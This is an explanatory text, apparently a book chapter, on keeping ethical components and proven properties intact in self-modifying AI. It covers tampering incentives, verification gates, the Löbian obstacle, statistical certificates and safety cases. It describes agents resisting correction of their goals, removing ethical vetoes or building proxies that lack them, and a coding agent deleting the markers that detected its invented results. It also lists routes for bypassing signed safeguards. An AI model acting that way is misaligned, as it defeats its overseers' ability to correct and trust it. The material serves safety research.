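Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a chess program. Its designers intend it to win games, but a bug in the text interface lets it submit a command that sets its utility to 1 for everything. Utility ranges from 0 to 1, so a permanent utility of 1 gives the highest possible total, 1/(1 − γ), or 10 when γ is 0.9. The researchers proved that this modification is always optimal for a hedonistic agent. In the worst case, the agent then acts only to survive and keep its utility at 1.

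An ignorant agent does not consider that the command will change how it acts later. If the edit carries no penalty and the agent's actions in the world are otherwise the same, it assigns equal value to submitting the command and not submitting it. It therefore has no reason to damage itself, but it may do so by accident.

A realistic agent foresees that a future self with a constant score would play bad chess. It judges this outcome by its current goal of winning, so it leaves its utility function alone. Everitt and colleagues proved that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts is also optimal under the original utility function. The proof considers each step in turn. If a new policy would act worse after some possible observation, installing it would lower the agent's current expected score, because the agent gives every observation some chance of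 occurring. An optimal policy would therefore not install it.

Hibbard had earlier shown only that some optimal policy leaves itself unmodified, which is also true of ignorant agents. The new theorem covers all optimal policies of a realistic agent, including those that break ties arbitrarily. Some may still modify themselves, for instance to run faster, but not in a way that lowers the original score.

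The theorem protects the original utility function, so an ethical component is safe under it only if that function gives enough weight to what the component does. In the example with a vetoed plan worth 10, a realistic agent whose goals ignore the violation foresees that its future self will be free to act without the component. It rates removing the component at 9, and does so. The same calculation that keeps the agent's goals stable leads it to treat the veto as an obstacle. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because an agent held back by a veto is not acting optimally by its own utility function to begin with.

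The model is also idealised. The agent optimises perfectly, knows exactly what each self-modification will do, and holds beliefs about the world that do not depend on its modifications. Everitt and colleagues regard relaxing the assumption that the agent knows the effects of its modifications as an important next step. A realistic chess agent might also keep its utility function but alter the program that reports the state of the board, so that false reports earn it rewards for games it has not won.

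### Constraints and valued ends

An external constraint stops an agent from doing something that its goals may favour, whereas an agent with a valued end has avoiding the harm as one of its goals. Charisi and colleagues write that an AI's motivation to behave ethically is "exclusively external" because it always comes from its designers. In that sense, a valued end is external too. But the agent's incentive to remove the component depends on whether it uses the value when it evaluates the removal.

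The exact wording of the value also matters. Suppose that designers add a penalty of −20 to the agent's goals, and that building a proxy without the component costs 1, the same as deleting the component. The results depend on what triggers the penalty:

| What triggers the −20 | Delete the component, then act | Build a proxy, then let it act |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 | 9 |
| Editing or deleting the component | −11 | 9 |
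| A report of a violation by the component | 9 | 9 |
| The harm itself, whoever carries it out | −11 | −11 |

Only the last version makes both routes worse than the permitted plan, which is worth 6. Omohundro anticipates the failure in the second row. He expects that a system given a "revulsion" to changing its own code would respond by building proxies. The third row resembles his example of a chess robot that tries to maximise an internal count of games won and can increase the count without playing. He recommends defining the goal by what should happen in the world.

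Ethical rules are hard to state correctly. Muehlhauser and Helm argue that rules inside a machine's goals would probably work no better than rules outside them, because words such as "harm" and "humans" are ambiguous. A machine that minimised human suffering might painlessly kill everyone, since nobody would then suffer. Omitting a harm from the definition is therefore a problem for both designs, but it may do more damage in the goals of a powerful optimiser. An external component only fails to block plans that cause the omitted harm, whereas the optimiser searches for the plan that scores best under the faulty definition.

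Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent will also resist if its designers specify the initial utility function incorrectly and later try to correct it. Developers can repair a faulty encoding like the smart home's if it is in a separate file, but if the encoding were the utility function of a capable realistic agent, the agent would have a reason to prevent the repair.

Similar problems affect agents that are supposed to improve their values as they learn. If learning would change the utility function, a realistic agent has a reason to turn itself into one that no longer learns. It may also stop exploring if exploration lowers its expected score. An ethical component imposed as an external constraint is easier to correct, but the agent may gain by removing it. If the agent instead values the component as an end, it has a reason to keep it even when the component is wrong.

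### An ethical robot with one line changed

People can change a component too. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, tested how large a change it takes to turn an ethical robot into a harmful one. They used two NAO humanoid robots in a version of the shell game, in which a player guesses which cup hides a ball. One robot played the human and had to choose between two buttons by walking to one of two marked positions. The other robot was its assistant and knew which button was correct.

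About once a second, the assistant's ethical layer considered five actions: do nothing, go to the left or right button, or point to the left or right button. It predicted the human's goal from the direction of movement and assumed that the human would follow any pointing. It then scored the predicted final positions of the human and of the robot itself. Each score was

1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

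where d is the distance in metres from the wrong button. Someone who ends up at the wrong button scores about 0.08, and someone more than a metre away scores almost 1. The layer enforced the action with the highest overall desirability, q, if the best and worst actions differed by more than 0.2.

The researchers changed only the line that calculates q. Let q_h be the score for the human and q_r the score for the robot:

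| Robot | Line for q | If the human heads for the correct button | If the human heads for the wrong button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | q = q_h | Does nothing | Points to the correct button |
| Competitive | q = q_r | Goes to the correct button itself | Goes to the correct button itself |
| Aggressive | q = −q_h | Points to the wrong button | Does nothing |

The paper shows three replications of each case, which is enough to establish that the change works in this set-up. However, the second robot was programmed to trust the pointing, and only an imaginary reward was at stake. The researchers also edited the line themselves, so the experiment did not involve self-modification. A robot with write access could make the same edit, and so could a dishonest manufacturer or a hacker. A proof about the original code would not apply to the edited code, whoever changed it.

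The parts that predict what the human will do were identical in all three robots. An aggressive robot with poor predictions would sometimes have helped by mistake, so accurate predictions make a compromised component more harmful. A formal property can also miss the change. For example, all three programs would satisfy the property that the layer enforces the action with the highest q whenever the scores differ enough. To catch the aggressive version, the property would have to include the human's interests, for example by requiring that the robot never point to a button it believes to be wrong.

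Ordinary users may also have a motive to tamper. In an example from Charisi and colleagues, children discover that driverless cars slow down near them and make a game of it. The delays annoy the passengers, and someone may disable the safeguard. This can happen even if the car has no goals of its own, because its owner compares trips with and without the safeguard.

### What signed code protects

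One reply to the objection is that current verified agents cannot change their ethical policy, because their designers fix it before deployment and give them no action that rewrites it. Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton (2009), in *Machine Ethics and Superintelligence*, accept that the simplifying assumptions of machine ethics reflect the near future well. They are concerned with agents of human-level ability or above, for which those assumptions may not hold. The reply is sound for an aircraft that runs Ethan, but it doesn't cover a language-model agent that can write and run programs.

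Engineers can also protect the component directly by running it on a separate processor whose memory the planner cannot write to, and by signing its code. To sign a file, a developer computes a short fingerprint of it and processes the fingerprint with a secret key. Before running the file, the device recomputes the fingerprint and checks it against the signature with a matching public key. Changing even one character almost certainly changes the fingerprint, so the device refuses to run the altered file. Signing would stop a hacker without the secret key from making the edit in the NAO experiment.

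Protecting the ethical component with a key would not stop a manufacturer who holds the key from changing the component. Vanderelst and Winfield consider a similar safeguard, in which a robot must authenticate its ethical rules with a secure server and shuts down if authentication fails. They think this is feasible but unlikely to deter determined hackers or unethical designers, and conclude that preventing misuse requires legislation.

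The main rejoinder is that signatures protect the file but not mediation. A valid signature shows that the component is unchanged. It does not show that every action passes through the component, or that the component receives accurate information:

| Attempt to get round the component | Does checking the component's signature detect it? |
|---|---|
| Delete a line of the ethical policy | Yes, at the next check |
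| Alter the runtime that executes the component | Only if the check also covers the runtime |
| Send a command by a route that skips the component | No |
| Falsify the data behind the annotations | No |
| Start an unconstrained program on another computer | No |
| Persuade an authorised person to sign a weaker policy | No |

Separation can do more than signing if engineers also apply it to the actuators. In a robot arm, they can wire the motors to accept commands only from the processor that runs the component. The planner then cannot move the arm any other way, even if it can write to everything else. This works because the arm has a few known motors. An agent with network access can also act through other computers and through the people who read its messages, and no single connection carries all of those actions. Engineers have to find and restrict each route separately. If they miss one,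 the agent can use it to bypass the component while the signature remains valid.

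## Checking each modification before it is accepted

Signed code suits a component that rarely changes, but a system that often rewrites itself needs a way to adopt useful changes without losing its proven properties. One option is a fixed gate that installs a proposed version only if there is evidence that the version still has the required property, such as always selecting the least unethical plan.

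Call this property P and the successive versions s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The guarantee comes from mathematical induction:

1. Engineers prove that s₀ satisfies P.
2. The gate replaces sₖ with sₖ₊₁ only after establishing that sₖ₊₁ satisfies P.
3. Every version that ever runs therefore satisfies P.

Computer scientists call such a property an invariant. Nobody has to predict what later versions will look like, and the argument holds for a billion modifications as well as for ten. But it has to be certain that each modification preserves P. If every modification had a one-in-a-million chance of losing P unnoticed, P would be lost about 1,000 times in a billion modifications.

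The induction needs three things:

- The gate is sound, which means that it never passes a version that lacks P.
- No version can start running without passing through the gate, and the system cannot edit the gate.
- P means the same thing in the new version as in the old one.

The last requirement is easy to overlook. Suppose P is the earlier rule that an aircraft never believes it is taxiing unless it believes it has clearance. An update makes the agent record clearance when it sends its request, instead of when the tower answers. P still holds, so the gate accepts the update, and the aircraft taxis without permission. To prevent this, engineers have to keep the way the agent acquires the belief unchanged, or include the tower's message in P.

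Developers of self-modifying language-model agents already try to stop the agents from bypassing checks on their modifications. These agents usually rewrite the model's harness (the prompts, tools and code around it) and leave the model alone. In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026), the agent cannot modify the safeguards, which include isolated test environments, limited network access and a check that accepts only edits to the harness. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) restricts edits to a list of approved parts. The agent may change the evaluator, the program that scores each version, only when its scores diverge from real-world results. This stricter rule makes sense because a lenient evaluator would pass later bad changes.

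The gate also has to check the whole new version, because two changes can be harmless separately and harmful together. For example, one update might let an agent save text from web pages, and a later one might make it follow saved instructions. After both updates, a stranger can give the agent orders by putting them on a web page. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) adds that an update can alter several parts at once, and that treating it as a single unit hides which lasting changes matter for safety.

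### Code that comes with a proof

Finding a proof can take a long time, but checking a finished proof is usually quick, because the checker only has to confirm that each step follows from earlier ones. In the 1990s, George Necula and Peter Lee used this difference to let an operating system safely run code from people it had no reason to trust. Their method, proof-carrying code, has four steps:

1. The operating system's designers publish a safety policy, for example that a program may read only certain parts of memory.
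2. The program's author attaches a formal proof that the program follows the policy.
3. The operating system works out, from the program's code, the exact statement that the proof must establish.
4. A small checker confirms that the proof establishes this statement, and only then does the program run.

If someone alters the program afterwards, the third step normally produces a different statement and the old proof fails. If the proof still succeeds, the altered program also follows the policy. Unlike a signature, which only shows who approved a program, the attached proof shows that the program follows the policy.

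A self-modifying system would write both the new code and its proof, and the gate would check the proof. Suppose the system proposes a faster way to compare plans in Ethan. The proof would have to show that, for every pair of sets of violated concerns, the new code gives the same answer as the definition of "more ethical". The gate could check the proof without any information about how the system found it or the reason for the change.

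The Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described in 2003, extends this idea to a program that can rewrite every part of itself. It starts with a problem solver, a proof searcher and a set of axioms that describe its hardware, its code, its surroundings and its utility function. It makes a change only after proving that

expected utility of changing now > expected utility of continuing to search

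The right-hand side includes any better changes the machine might find later. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Statistical Gödel Machines* that the axioms can include probabilities, so uncertainty is not the obstacle. The practical difficulty is obtaining an accurate model and a proof for a change to a complex learning system.

The Gödel machine's proofs concern utility, so they protect an ethical property only if the utility function accounts for it. If the function omits a harm, the machine can correctly prove that a change causing that harm is worth making. The machine can also replace its own proof searcher, whereas the inductive argument assumes that the check on each modification stays fixed.

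### Why an incomplete test is enough

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, limits what any gate can do. No program can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

No test can correctly classify every program as harmless or harmful. If such a test existed, one could write a program Q that runs the test on Q's own code. Q then does something harmful if the result is "harmless" and does nothing if the result is "harmful", so the test is wrong about Q in either case.

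But a gate does not have to classify every program. It can search for a proof for an hour and reject the program if it finds none. Suppose a program Q causes harm if this gate accepts it and does nothing otherwise. A sound gate cannot accept Q, so it rejects Q, which is then harmless. Rejecting a harmless program may lose an improvement, but it does not break the induction.

In practice, programmers can make a proof easier to find by using simple loops and a limited number of states. Rice's theorem also concerns programs with unlimited memory. A model checker can settle any temporal-logic property of a finite model given enough time, which is why AJPF could give definite answers about Ethan.

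### The Löbian obstacle

Proving each version safe separately is a lot of work, so a self-improving agent might prefer to approve a whole line of successors at once. It could argue that its successor will do only what the successor has proved safe, and that whatever the successor has proved safe is safe. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied agents that approve building agents much like themselves. They found that the simplest form of this argument fails when both agents use the same logic, a problem they called the Löbian obstacle, after the logician Martin Löb.

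Let T be the theory in which the agent reasons, meaning its axioms and rules of inference, and write Prov(φ) for "T proves φ". The agent takes an action only if T proves that the action is safe, and its successor follows the same rule. To approve the successor, the agent has to prove in T that each action b the successor takes is safe. From the successor's code, it can establish

successor does b → Prov(b is safe)

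It still needs

Prov(b is safe) → b is safe

By Löb's theorem, T can prove "Prov(φ) → φ" only if it also proves φ, even though the implication looks obvious because a good theory should not prove falsehoods. So if the agent could prove this implication in T for every claim that an action is safe, T would prove that every action is safe, including the harmful ones. If T could prove it for every statement, T would prove all statements, true and false, and would be useless.

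Löb's proof uses a sentence ψ that refers to itself, much as Q does. Assume that T proves Prov(φ) → φ.

1. Choose ψ so that T proves ψ ↔ (Prov(ψ) → φ). A standard result in logic guarantees that such a sentence exists.
2. If T proves ψ, it also proves Prov(ψ), because it can verify a finished proof. By the definition of ψ, it then proves φ. T can reproduce this reasoning, so it proves Prov(ψ) → Prov(φ).
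3. Together with the assumption, this gives Prov(ψ) → φ.
4. By the definition of ψ, T therefore proves ψ.
5. T then proves Prov(ψ) as well, and from step 3 it proves φ.

An agent can approve a successor if its own theory is stronger. Let T₀ be an ordinary theory, and let each Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ plus the axiom that whatever Tₙ proves is true. An agent that reasons in T₃ can then approve a successor that reasons in T₂, which leads to this chain:

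T₃ → T₂ → T₁ → T₀

The agent with T₀ cannot approve any further successor in this way. An agent that starts with T₁₀ can approve ten generations of successors, but each generation has a weaker theory than the one before, although the modifications were meant to improve the agent.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff showed that technical methods can avoid the obstacle, but they considered the problem only partly solved. In one method, the theory contains an unspecified number κ, and the agent accepts a weakened version of whatever its successor proves, with κ reduced by one. Every generation can then use the same theory. Limiting the length of proofs does not solve the problem by itself, because a version of Löb's theorem also applies to reasoners with limited resources.

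*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) reports an observation by Stuart Armstrong that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically. Armstrong did not show that such agents would keep their properties from one generation to the next, but the paper sketches conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility do. These are basic theoretical results, and nobody can yet use them to approve a change to a working system.

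### A fixed checker outside the system

The induction at the start of this section avoids the obstacle because the checker never has to prove that its own logic is reliable. It reads the code of one concrete successor and looks for a proof of P. For Ethan, the proof would trace the instructions that compare plans and show that they select the least unethical plan. It would not depend on anything the successor believes or proves. Engineers need good reasons to rely on the checker, but they can get these from outside it by keeping it small and reviewing it thoroughly. The chain of weaker theories never starts because the checker stays the same.

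The obstacle returns if the successor does whatever it can prove safe, because a checker that uses the same logic cannot approve such a successor in advance. To avoid this, engineers can give the successor a weaker logic than the checker's, or they can leave its reasoning unapproved and have the checker review each action and its proof. In the second case, the checker acts as an ethical governor.

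One drawback of a fixed checker is that the system cannot improve it. If people replace it with a better one, they have to justify the replacement themselves. The checker also rejects designs it cannot analyse. If a self-improving system proposed replacing Ethan's written comparison with a neural network, the checker would probably find no proof, however good the network was.

Checking every new version also takes time. AJPF took 21 to 25 seconds for each of the four properties in Ethan's intruder scenario, so it could recheck an edited version in about a minute and a half. For the NAO robot with three tasks, checking each of the three laws took 64 to 76 hours. Checking all three in sequence would take eight to ten days per edit.

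### Sharing out an error budget

When behaviour depends on a neural network, there is often no proof to check, so the gate has to rely on tests. Tests sometimes pass a bad change by chance. If each bad change has a 5% chance of passing and the tests are independent, the chance of accepting at least one of 20 bad changes is about 64%.

A gate can instead limit the total chance of error, δ, and give each test a smaller share than the one before. One schedule allows the k-th test an error rate of

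αₖ = 6δ / (π²k²)

The shares add up to δ because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6. The chance of at least one error is at most the sum of the separate chances, whether or not the tests are independent. So with δ = 5%, the chance of at least one error stays within 5% however many changes the system proposes.

The cost is that later changes need more evidence. Suppose the gate must establish that a new version breaks an ethical rule in fewer than 0.1% of decisions, and that it accepts only versions with no violations in their trials. The required number of trials is approximately ln(1/αₖ) / 0.001:

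| Test | Allowed error | Total allowed so far | Trials without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 3.04% | 3.04% | 3,500 |
| 2nd | 0.76% | 3.80% | 4,900 |
| 10th | 0.03% | 4.71% | 8,100 |
| 100th | 0.0003% | 4.97% | 12,700 |

The gate must count every test, including those that a change fails. If a restart reset the count, the system could get the large first share again after each restart.

### The Statistical Gödel Machine

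Wu and colleagues build a complete procedure around such a budget. Their Statistical Gödel Machine replaces the Gödel machine's proof with a statistical certificate that a new version scores better than the current one. The system may change its model, training procedure or task code, but not the evaluator, the access to test data, the certificate program or the record of the budget. For each change, the procedure is:

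1. Propose candidates, and compare them on development data if desired.
2. Choose one, and freeze both it and the rules for testing it.
3. Reserve its share of the error budget before looking at any confirmation data.
4. Test the candidate and the current version on the same examples, and install the candidate only if the evidence meets the required level.
5. Record the result and the spent share, then continue from whichever version is now running.

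Wu and colleagues prove that, if each certificate is valid, the chance of ever installing a change that is not an improvement is at most δ. They ran the procedure on an image classifier with 100 classes, using a slightly different schedule with shares of δ/[k(k + 1)]. The proposed changes were lower learning rates, which make training adjust the network in smaller steps. Each confirmation used 25,000 random draws from a fixed pool of images.

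| Attempt | Allowed error | Accuracy gain in development | Accuracy gain in confirmation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | +11.69 points | +11.95 points | Installed |
| 2 | 0.83% | +0.43 points | −0.02 points | Rejected |

The second attempt shows why the data for choosing a change should be separate from the data for approving it. The candidate looked slightly better during development, but the gain disappeared on the confirmation images. A single run with two attempts cannot show how often the gate would make mistakes over a long period.

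In one simulation, the system adjusted a program that estimates integrals, in 2,000 runs of 40 rounds each. When it accepted any change that passed a quick screening test, 76.5% of the runs included at least one change that did not help. With the full procedure, no run did, but the procedure needed about nine times as many evaluations. An ordinary test with a fixed 5% error rate also accepted no unhelpful changes in this simulation, with fewer evaluations than the full procedure.

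In four other simulated settings, the shrinking budget cut the share of runs with a mistake from 3.35–3.95% to at most 0.2%. Almost all the mistakes it prevented involved changes with no effect, and the system's final score was lower because it also rejected more of the useful changes. The team calculated that a test limited to 512 observations would confirm one modest improvement 28.7% of the time at a fixed 5% error rate, but only 4.6% of the time with the tenth test's share of the budget. They also proved that if the strength of each test's evidence has a fixed limit, the system will almost surely accept only finitely many changes.

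These certificates require a new version to strictly outperform the current one on a chosen score. If engineers used ethical compliance as the score, no new version could pass once the current version broke no rules, however useful the new version was in other ways. A check meant to preserve a property should instead require that the new version be no worse than the current one, within a small margin.

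If the margin lets each change raise the violation rate by 0.1 percentage points, though, 50 changes can raise it by five points. Researchers who study the approval of updates to medical software call this gradual decline "bio-creep". A gate can prevent it by holding every version to the same fixed ceiling, as in the table of trials above, instead of only comparing each version with the previous one. A low average rate can still include a rare catastrophe, and Wu and colleagues note that their result does not limit such losses.

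### Accepting changes on benchmark results

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues presented in 2025, keeps an archive of coding agents that can rewrite their own code. It tests each new version on programming tasks, without requiring a proof or a statistical certificate. Versions with better results are more likely to become the starting point for later ones. On SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs, the best score rose from 20% to 50%.

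The search also showed why the evaluator needs protection. In one experiment, the researchers tried to stop agents from inventing results for tools they had not run. One version got a high score by removing the markers that the researchers used to detect invented results. The problem remained, but a gate that relied on that score would have accepted the change.

Repeated selection on the same data makes scores less reliable even if nothing interferes with the evaluator. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) gives the example of a learner that sorts numbers into two classes by the sign of a polynomial and can raise the polynomial's degree whenever this improves its results. A polynomial of degree 9 can fit any labels, even random ones, on ten different points, so a perfect score on ten examples is no evidence that the learner will classify the next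 one correctly.

Wang and colleagues prove that, if all examples are independent and come from one fixed distribution, a self-modifying system keeps its general guarantee of learning if and only if the whole family of models it can reach has limited capacity. One measure of capacity is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. They propose accepting a modification only if it passes two gates. It must improve results on separate validation data by at least a margin τ, and the new version must stay within a capacity limit K(m) that depends on the number m of training examples.

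The two gates preserve the ability to learn, which is not an ethical property. But the study also illustrates that a sound gate preserves only the property people chose for it. The agent in Wang and colleagues' model makes a change only after formally proving that the change will immediately raise the agent's utility on the available evidence. Even if every proof is correct, the agent can lose the ability to learn a task it could learn before.

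In their later paper on why certificates for current behaviour do not cover future learning, Wang and colleagues suggest preserving further properties. After an edit, a fixed batch of corrections should still change the system's behaviour. They also propose that some of the system's capacity to adapt be reserved for future corrections, so that ordinary improvements cannot use it up. Engineers could include both properties in P, although they would have to measure the response to corrections rather than prove it.

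### Certificates for self-evolving agents

SEA, a language-model agent described in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026), applies an error budget to changes in its harness. The underlying model stays frozen, and the agent can modify only the harness and a small program that selects strategy instructions. To assess a change to the harness, an acceptance gate runs the old and new versions on the same tasks and calculates a lower bound on the gain that remains valid however often the results are checked. The gate then subtracts an allowance for how the change may shift the agent's results, and accepts the change if the remainder is no worse than a small tolerated loss.

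SEA gives the kth change a share proportional to 1/(k log²(k + 1)). With a total of 5%, the first change would get 3.07% and the tenth 0.026%. The statistical tools come from published work, but Sengupta has not proved that they remain valid together when the agent's own changes affect the data it is tested on.

The experiments provide little evidence about this gate. SEA's full set of methods raised the number of bugs that GPT-5.5 fixed from 29 to 34 out of 52, but Sengupta had turned the harness gate off for these runs because a round with it took about 90 minutes, compared with about seven for the other scheduled methods combined. In a separate run with only the gate on, the gate accepted no changes, so the configuration was in effect the same as in the control run that fixed 29 bugs. The gate-only run fixed 36. Chance can therefore produce a difference of seven, which is more than the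 gain of five from the full set.

A simpler check in SEA showed the value of testing a repair before accepting it. About half of the agent's proposed edits did not apply to the code, and stray formatting marks were a plausible cause. Removing the marks from 34 recorded failures fixed none of them, so the check rejected the repair. Like the harness gate, this check measures how well the agent does its task. None of SEA's certificates shows that the agent follows an ethical rule.

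### Whether checking can keep pace

How fast a system can safely improve depends on how fast the gate can check its changes. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the resources needed for verification and evaluation limit the performance that reliable self-modification can reach.

Checking each modification before it is accepted is likely to become harder as AI systems do more of the work of building AI. If these systems propose changes faster than people did, people will have less time to review each one.

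A gate that takes 90 minutes per change can check 16 changes a day. If a system proposes 200 a day, the gate can check 8% of them. Leaving the rest uninstalled keeps the guarantee but slows the system's development, which gives developers a reason to install some changes unchecked. The induction then fails at the first unchecked version, because that version may lack P and may also be able to bypass the gate. Checking a random sample would help developers estimate how many changes are bad, but it would not restore the guarantee.

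Checking a modification can take less time than training it. In the image-classifier experiment, training three candidates took about 70 minutes and the confirmation test took about half a minute. Accuracy is easy to measure because every image gives a result. Measuring rare harms takes far more trials, and a trial that involves people or a moving vehicle may take minutes instead of milliseconds.

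Engineers can reduce the amount of checking by keeping the ethical component small and separate. If a change does not touch the component, its runtime or its connections to the rest of the system, the proof about its choices still holds, and the gate can confirm this just by comparing file hashes. A new planner or camera model can still change which options reach the component and how accurate their annotations are, so the gate has to test both again.

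## What the proof can support in certification and safety cases

A gate controls whether a new version of a system may replace the old one, but someone must first decide whether the system may operate at all. For an aircraft, a regulator decides, and the manufacturer has to justify approval. In many safety-critical industries, manufacturers do this with a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. An assurance case has the same form but can also cover other qualities, such as security.

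A safety case starts with a claim about the whole system. An argument splits this claim into smaller ones that would together establish it, and each of them needs evidence. Suppose a lift manufacturer claims that the doors will not crush a passenger's hand. This follows if the sensor detects a hand and the doors reopen whenever the sensor detects something. Engineers can support the first claim by testing the sensor with hands of different sizes and the second by model-checking the program that controls the doors, but the argument depends on both results.

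A model-checking result supports one of the smaller claims in a safety case. The assumptions behind the proof become further claims, and most of them need evidence from testing, simulation or monitoring.

A regulator who accepts the safety case may certify the system. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, describe certification as a legal rather than scientific assessment, in which an independent body checks that a system complies with regulations. A certificate means that the remaining risk is legally acceptable, but it does not guarantee that the system is safe.

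### A short case for the low-fuel aircraft

In the Ethan example, an aircraft low on fuel lands on an empty road. Its safety case could include the claim that if the aircraft runs low on fuel by day over a surveyed region and cannot reach a runway, it lands at the least harmful site within reach. The claim is limited to daylight and surveyed regions because evidence about cameras and maps applies only to conditions like those in which engineers collected it.

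The argument is that the component selects the best-ranked site it receives, and that the five conditions connect this selection to the actual landing.

| Smaller claim | Possible evidence | Gap to admit |
|---|---|---|
| The component selects the best-ranked site | AJPF checks every combination of violated concerns | The check covers only the numbers of sites that the verifier included |
| Mediation | Engineers inspect the connections to the flight controls and try to send landing commands by other routes | A remote pilot can override the component |
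| Faithful annotation | Test flights pass over sites with known hazards | A site can change before touchdown |
| Vocabulary coverage | Pilots, farmers and residents review the list of harms | Nobody can show that the list is complete, and the published one omits animals |
| Option coverage | In simulated emergencies, engineers compare the planner's sites with a full search of the map | The published scenario used a hard-coded planner, so it provides no evidence |
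| Integrity | The installed program has the same hash as the program that AJPF checked | The runtime may differ |

Published work on Ethan supplies evidence for the first row. A manufacturer would have to collect the rest.

The gap under mediation is deliberate. Webster and colleagues assume that a remote pilot can always take control of an unmanned aircraft. A pilot who does so can choose a worse landing site than the component would have. The manufacturer can limit the claim to landings without an override or add the pilot's training to the evidence.

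The gap under faithful annotation can change the decision. Suppose the descent takes one minute and a car uses the road every ten minutes on average. If cars arrive at random, the chance that one appears before touchdown is 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 10%. If one does, the people in it add a violation of rank 5, so the road's row changes from 01010 to 11010, and the field with power lines, at 01111, becomes the best site. The safety case therefore needs a monitor that rechecks the road during the descent, and evidence that the aircraft can still reach another site if the monitor detects a car.

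A case like this also helps engineers decide what to improve. Suppose tests show that a wrong label affects at most 2% of emergencies and that the planner misses the best site in at most 5%. Together, these two faults affect at most 7% of emergencies. A better planner can reduce that figure, but further proofs about the component cannot, because both faults arise outside it. The 7% is not a limit on all bad landings, because nobody can put a comparable number on the harms that the policy omits.

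### Matching the evidence to the decision

Fisher and colleagues divide an autonomous system into three layers. The reactions layer handles fast physical control, as an autopilot does. The rules layer follows written rules, such as the Rules of the Air, in normal situations. The principles layer decides what to do when something exceptional happens and there may be good reason to break a rule. An ethical component belongs mainly to this layer.

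They compare five ways of collecting evidence:

| Method | What it can establish | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Model checking | Every run of a program or model meets a requirement | The model or the requirement may be wrong |
| Theorem proving | A requirement follows from written definitions | It takes expert work, and a failed proof gives no automatic counterexample |
| Static analysis | Code contains likely defects, which a tool finds without running it | The tool has no information about what the programmer intended |
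| Runtime verification | The current run meets a requirement | Some violations are unacceptable even if a monitor detects them |
| Testing | The system behaved correctly in the runs that somebody tried | It cannot show that bad behaviour never occurs |

For the principles layer, Fisher and colleagues found model checking of BDI programs, some theorem proving, and runtime governors, but knew of no proposals for testing. None of the five methods is enough for a whole autonomous system.

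All of them also need a precise requirement, and regulations written for people often leave out the important parts. Fisher and colleagues suggest starting from the way authorities license people for the same job. Where a pilot has to show physical skill, engineers can test in simulation how well the software controls the aircraft. A written exam needs more adaptation, because software could memorise every answer without being able to apply any of them. The assessor should put the software in situations where it has to use the knowledge.

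Licensing also covers the relative importance of rules. In one example, a drone is about to crash, and its operator should warn air traffic control and then let it cross a prohibited boundary around an unpopulated area, because obeying the boundary and crashing among people would be worse. A verifier can prove that a program follows this priority if the program contains it explicitly, but if the priority exists only in a neural network's weights, an assessor has to test the behaviour in scenarios.

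The hardest requirements to find are those that nobody writes down for people. Human pilots would notice if a wing came off, so no rule requires them to keep checking that both are attached. In one incident, an engine exploded and set off many alerts that seemed unrelated, but the pilot worked out what had happened and landed safely. An ethical component that receives only the alerts may choose correctly among plans that the damaged aircraft can no longer carry out.

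The regulator also has to state how much the system must do. An automated air traffic controller can prevent all conflicts between aircraft by grounding them, just as a smart home can avoid every forbidden action by doing nothing. Fisher and colleagues therefore want specifications to include a minimum level of service, such as a maximum wait for permission to take off.

The law sometimes forbids an exception that an ethical component is supposed to make. According to Fisher and colleagues, German law at the time did not let drivers exceed a speed limit even to save a life, because nobody may endanger one person to save another. A car that ranked saving a life above obeying the speed limit could therefore fail certification there even if its proof were flawless.

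### Keeping the learned parts away from the main decisions

Developers can make a safety case easier to build by deciding early which components may use machine learning. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* recommends explicit, logic-based software for high-level decisions, and machine learning for narrower tasks such as recognising objects. The rest of the system should then prevent an error in a machine-learning component from spreading.

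*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (October 2022) makes the same recommendation, though its age makes it weak evidence of what its authors would advise for the newest systems. In its architecture, a BDI agent makes the executive decisions, such as where a robot should go next, and AJPF can check them. An "explainer" beside the agent answers people's questions about its choices. All the system's information passes through the agent and the explainer, or reaches them at the same time as it reaches other parts.

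In the worked example, a rover measures radiation in a nuclear waste store, and an inspector asks why it cannot go to a certain point. The explainer has the agent evaluate the instruction without moving the rover, and reports that the point is too close to a storage drum. This lets an inspector test a safety rule much as they might question a human worker. Each answer covers one instruction in one situation, while AJPF can check the rule for every combination of beliefs. Both the answers and the AJPF check depend on the map, and if a drum is missing from it, the agent may accept the instruction.

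The architecture is a design that had yet to be implemented. It also suits a rover better than it suits the language-model agents described earlier, in which the learned part writes the plan.

### From research demonstrations to a certificate

Webster and colleagues explained in 2014 that manufacturers of unmanned aircraft wanted settled regulations before investing in autonomous ones. Regulators, however, were reluctant to write any while no autonomous aircraft routinely shared airspace with other aircraft.

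Webster and colleagues proposed virtual aircraft as part of the solution. They formalised 23 properties for their agent, 15 of which came from interviews with experts about good airmanship. The model checker found that an early version of the agent violated one property, and the team traced and fixed the fault. After model checking the agent, they connected it to a flight simulator. Simulation can reveal inaccuracies in the model used in the proof, and engineers can then correct the model or the agent and repeat the check.

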